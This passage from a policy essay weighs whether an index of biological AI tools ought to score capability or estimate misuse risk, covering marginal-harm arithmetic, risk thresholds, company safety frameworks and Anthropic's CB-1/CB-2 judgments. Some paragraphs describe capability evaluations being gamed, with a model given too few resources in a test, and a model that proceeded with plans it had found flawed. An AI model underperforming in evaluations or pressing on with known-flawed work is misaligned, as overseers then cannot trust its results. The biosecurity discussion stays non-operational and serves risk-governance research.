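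The ranking changes too, and tool B, which came first when the assessor looked at each tool alone, now comes last. Withdrawing tool A would leave only the original 50 units from tool C, so it would prevent 299.5 units. Withdrawing tool C would leave the original 100 from tool A, so it would prevent 249.5. Withdrawing tool B would still prevent 200. The amounts for tools A and C can't be added together, because both include the harm that depends on having both tools. Their sum, 549, is more than the total harm the two tools contribute. An assessor who works through a list of tools one at a time will miss these interactions. They can also occur when an AI agent operates a biological tool, a use that the Frontier Model Forum gives particular attention.

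Tools that do the same job have the opposite effect. Suppose a second company released an exact copy of tool B to the same 100,000 people. Compared with a world that had neither version, either one alone would add 200 units a year, and both together would also add 200, so withdrawing only one would prevent no harm.

Real tools are seldom exact copies of each other, and how far one replaces another depends on what attackers know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, stress that terrorists can research different ways to attack before they choose one. Attackers who do this will switch to another tool if one is withdrawn. But if attackers use the first tool they find, withdrawing a popular one may prevent nearly all the harm suggested by its score when assessed alone, even when an equally good tool is available.

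## Should an index score capability or estimate risk?

For most of the thousand or more biological AI tools, nobody has the data to calculate how much harm withdrawing the tool would prevent. The designers of an index can score what the tools can do and leave others to assess the risk, or they can estimate the risk themselves and accept that the estimate will be rough.

### The case for scoring capability

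A second team can check a capability score by repeating the test. If developers report that three in ten of the proteins a model designed work, another laboratory can make the proteins and count how many do. An estimate of how many people will try to start an epidemic next year can't be checked by repeating an experiment. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would like risk estimates to play a larger part in companies' decisions, but they consider capability test results much less uncertain than those estimates.

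The information needed to estimate risk is also split between AI companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about dangerous people. A panel of biologists scoring tools for an index may have neither kind of information, so it does better to judge only capability, as the National Academies' committee did in 2025.

A capability score can also give warning before anyone attempts an attack. This matters most for tools that people can download, because a developer can't take back the copies. Few people may want to misuse a tool when it comes out, but many more may want to five years later, as the rise in jihadist attacks during the 2010s suggests. A risk estimate could allow for future attackers, but only if someone could forecast them.

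### The case for estimating risk

Acting on a capability score has drawbacks. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model with classifiers that detect biological topics and, in its apps, pass those requests to an older model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that the classifiers sometimes affected a comically broad range of biological questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that the company put broad coverage first to launch sooner, and promises more precise detection later.

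Restricting a tool is worth the cost to researchers only if it prevents enough harm. Righetti's valuation comes to about $8 million per death, so a restriction that costs researchers $80 million a year would have to prevent about ten deaths a year. An official can't tell from a capability score of 5 out of 5 whether restricting the tool would prevent that many.

Regulators and safety teams also have limited time. If they ranked the tools in the three-tool example by capability, they would look first at the one that adds the least expected harm and last at the simple, popular one that adds the most. Koessler and colleagues see a similar problem in company policies, which in 2024 seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could lead to disaster, not how likely it was to. The resulting thresholds may be needlessly strict if attackers can't get the model or society has improved its defenses.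 Without a common unit such as expected deaths, the thresholds may also be inconsistent, for example by allowing far more risk from cyberattacks than from biology.

A capability index also involves guesses about harm. As with the Global Risk Index, choosing which capabilities to score requires a judgment about severity.

### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise for companies that develop general-purpose models. They distinguish three kinds of threshold, each of which marks a level above which extra safety measures become necessary:

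- A *compute threshold* concerns the amount of calculation that went into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Compute is easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk, so they would use it only as a first filter.
- A *capability threshold* concerns what the model can do.
- A *risk threshold* concerns the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

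Under their proposal, a company or, preferably, a regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, which describes how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm, and use it to find the capability at which the risk would become too high. That capability becomes the threshold, and the company then mainly tests for it.

A simplified risk model shows what the conversion involves. Let T be the largest acceptable increase in the yearly probability of an epidemic, n the number of attempts a year by people who use the AI system, e the chance that a successful attempt becomes an epidemic, and u the system's uplift, in this case the amount it adds to the chance that an attempt succeeds. As long as the probabilities are small, the risk is acceptable if

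n × u × e ≤ T, or u ≤ T ÷ (n × e)

Suppose that T is 0.1% and e is 20%.

| Attempts a year (n) | Largest acceptable uplift (u) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 1 percentage point |
| 5 | 0.1 percentage points |

Righetti's estimates of how many PhD biologists would attack varied a hundredfold, and a hundredfold uncertainty about the number of attempts makes the capability threshold equally uncertain. A large trial could detect an uplift of 10 percentage points but almost certainly not one of 0.1 points. The acceptable level of risk, T, is just as hard to choose. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

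The proposal therefore still requires a guess about intent, but at an earlier stage. This is an improvement because someone makes the guess before anyone knows which product it will hold back. A company that decides afterwards has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable. For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds, not determine them, and they would let a company keep a threshold that looks too lenient if it had good reason to distrust the estimate.

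The compromise works less well for an index. A company with one popular chatbot can assume that its users stay roughly the same from one version to the next, so n changes slowly and a single threshold makes sense. In an index, one tool might have a hundred users and another a hundred thousand. An uplift of 1 percentage point could be acceptable for the first and far too high for the second. The index would need a separate threshold for each level of access, and its designers would have to estimate risk to set them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a related criticism of developers' and regulators' thresholds, which specify what a developer must do as capability rises but hardly address who may obtain that capability.

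### What developers do now

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists them first among the components that 12 companies' policies share. Meta comes a little closer to estimating risk. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), it ties its thresholds to how much a model would facilitate particular threat scenarios, and says it also considers the technology's benefits.

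Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The table gives its June 2026 judgments on Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has some safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model would help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A well-resourced team |
| What it would help them do | Make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential, and use them | Develop and use new ones, with the model in place of a world-leading specialist |
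| Does Mythos 5 have the capability? | Anthropic assumes so | No, but it is near the border |
| Catastrophic risk, given the safeguards | Low but not negligible | Low, but higher than for any earlier model, and with significant uncertainty |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross the CB-2 threshold, which requires a model to *replace* a rare specialist. A model that only makes a team of specialists faster and more likely to succeed stays below CB-2, although it also makes harm more likely. An index that recorded only which thresholds a model had crossed would therefore give Mythos 5 the same entry as several weaker models, even though Anthropic thought it carried more risk than any of them.

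Some of the strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, designed a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant specialist did better than all three teams with one. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But there were only six teams and no control group, since every team used Mythos 5. Evidence against CB-2 included that Mythos 5 rarely came up with anything reviewers considered new, and that it went ahead with plans in which it had found flaws. Anthropic also could not check experimentally whether the model's biological designs would work.

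Anthropic's statement about risk includes an assessment of threat, which no capability test could supply. Anthropic thought that a determined state with ample resources might have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model, for instance by stealing it, but did not believe that such states were making this a priority. It put no probability on that judgment about their priorities.

In July, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of the public evidence, agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2. But it objected that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological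 risks.

### How far company and government frameworks estimate risk

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts methods from other high-risk industries. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%. Only Meta and xAI, which scored 41% and 31% for risk modeling, published concrete scenarios or causal paths. No company published probabilities or severities for its risk models. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside their own models, such as attackers' growing abilities, so in terms of the formula above, the companies monitor u and largely ignore n.

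One of the criteria Stelling and colleagues used is questionable. They looked for a limit on risk expressed as probability multiplied by severity, and found none. Kaplan and Garrick wouldn't have wanted such a limit, and Koessler and colleagues report that regulators more often set a separate maximum probability for each number of deaths. None of the companies seems to have published limits of that kind either, so the broader finding that they lack a published numerical limit on risk still holds. The study also covers only what companies had put in writing, which may be better or worse than what they do, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the study scored.

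Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a framework, written with the organization Concordia AI, that separates threat from capability. The framework analyzes each danger under three headings: the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that enables the harm. An assessor can therefore record that a model has become more capable while the threat has stayed the same. The framework's "red lines" mark unacceptable outcomes, and its "yellow lines" mark scenarios that could lead to them.

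In the biological part of the study, however, the researchers tested mainly what models know and can do, and how often they refuse. They could not rule out that most of their 18 models had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry, and thought they would need detailed threat modeling to claim anything more. The threat heading is also very broad. The framework's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists the threat source for misuse as "external malicious actors", which is the same for every model and so can't help anyone rank them. An update, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, covers five areas of risk, none of which is biology.

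European law gives companies a reason to consider probability. Article 56 of the AI Act, which provides for codes of practice, calls for measures against systemic risks to take account of how severe and probable those risks are. Koessler and colleagues suggest risk thresholds as one way to do this. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Stelling and colleagues, it must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a sample document linked to the code's chapter on safety and security, has headings for forecasts, adequacy assessments and responsibility for systemic risk. Article 56 gives no figure for acceptable risk, so somebody else has to set the limit.

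### Rankings that help attackers, and scores that developers manipulate

Publishing either kind of ranking might help attackers choose a tool. A good estimate of marginal risk would help them more than a capability score, because it would account for which tools improve people's chances of success.

The designers of an index can withhold the tools' names, as the Global Risk Index's designers did. Under its older policy, Anthropic shared its list of worrying capabilities only with selected organizations, such as the AI Safety Institute, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Secrecy prevents outside checks and may keep developers from learning that their own tools are on the list. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and the totals, tell each developer its own results, and give the full list to governments that can act on it. The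 names could be published once developers have added safeguards, much as security researchers often wait until a software flaw is fixed before describing it. Waiting for safeguards would not work for tools that people have already downloaded.

Withholding the names of assessed tools is harder to justify when the tools are well known. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes a platform on which Concordia AI tracks models from 15 leading developers for several dangers, including biological ones. An attacker learns little from seeing well-known chatbots listed there, but might learn a great deal from the name of an obscure design program.

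Developers may also try to improve the score without reducing the danger. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates, which are easy to produce and hard to refute because the subject is so uncertain. Among other remedies, they suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that nobody estimates the total risk directly. Regulators could also check the estimates.

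Capability scores can also be manipulated. A developer can give a model too little time or computing power to show what it can do. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suspect that this happened in one test, where they estimate that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, though they don't claim that Anthropic meant to hold the model back.

A company can also change its thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results in cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI has not published an explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether these results led it to remove the thresholds.

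A capability score is probably still harder to fake than a risk estimate, at least for downloadable tools, because an outsider can repeat the test. Some attempts to improve a score are also welcome. For example, a developer who starts checking users' identities to get a better rating makes the tool harder to misuse.

### A profile instead of a score

An index does not have to reduce each tool to one number. It could publish a profile with separate entries for capability, access, severity and likelihood, and a range for each. Likelihood is best divided into the number of attempts and the added chance that an attempt succeeds, since trials can provide evidence only about the second. An invented profile might look like this:

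| Entry | Best estimate | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 30% of designs work | 20% to 40% | Tests in two laboratories |
| Access | 5,000 users, free to download | 2,000 to 20,000 | Download counts |
| Severity of a successful attack | 50 deaths | 1 to 2,000 | Expert judgment |
| Likelihood: attempts a year | Unknown | Unknown | None in public |
| Likelihood: added chance of success | 2 percentage points | 0 to 6 | One small trial |

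A government with secret intelligence could fill in the missing entry. If it expected one attempt every ten years, the best estimate of the added harm would be 0.1 × 0.02 × 50, or 0.1 deaths a year. The top of each range gives 0.1 × 0.06 × 2,000, or 12 deaths a year. Most of the difference comes from severity, for which the top of the range is 40 times the best estimate, compared with three times for the added chance of success. The government could use this breakdown to decide whether to fund more research on severity, which it couldn't do with a composite score of 3.7 out of 5.

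The main drawback of profiles is that they seldom give a clear ranking. One tool clearly ranks above another only if it is more worrying on every entry. If an index had four unrelated entries, the chance that a particular tool in a pair was higher on all four would be (½)⁴, or 1 in 16. Either tool could be the higher one, so an official could rank about one pair in eight. An index of 57 tools has 1,596 pairs, so the official could rank about 200 of them and would have to argue about the other 1,400 or so. More pairs could be ranked if tools that scored high on one entry tended to score high on the rest, and fewer if many of the ranges overlapped.

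Busy readers will still be tempted to make a ranking. A journalist may quote the capability entry and call it risk, and an official may add up entries with different units. The index can reduce this problem by stating which entries each decision requires. For example, deciding which tools to test further might require only capability and access, but deciding whether to restrict a tool would require all the entries, plus the burden on legitimate users.

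Profiles also take more work than scores. Experts can judge a tool's capability from papers and a few tests, but even a small trial of uplift requires volunteers and money. For most of the thousand or more biological tools, an index could probably fill in only capability and access. It would have to choose a few dozen tools for full profiles without knowing their risk.
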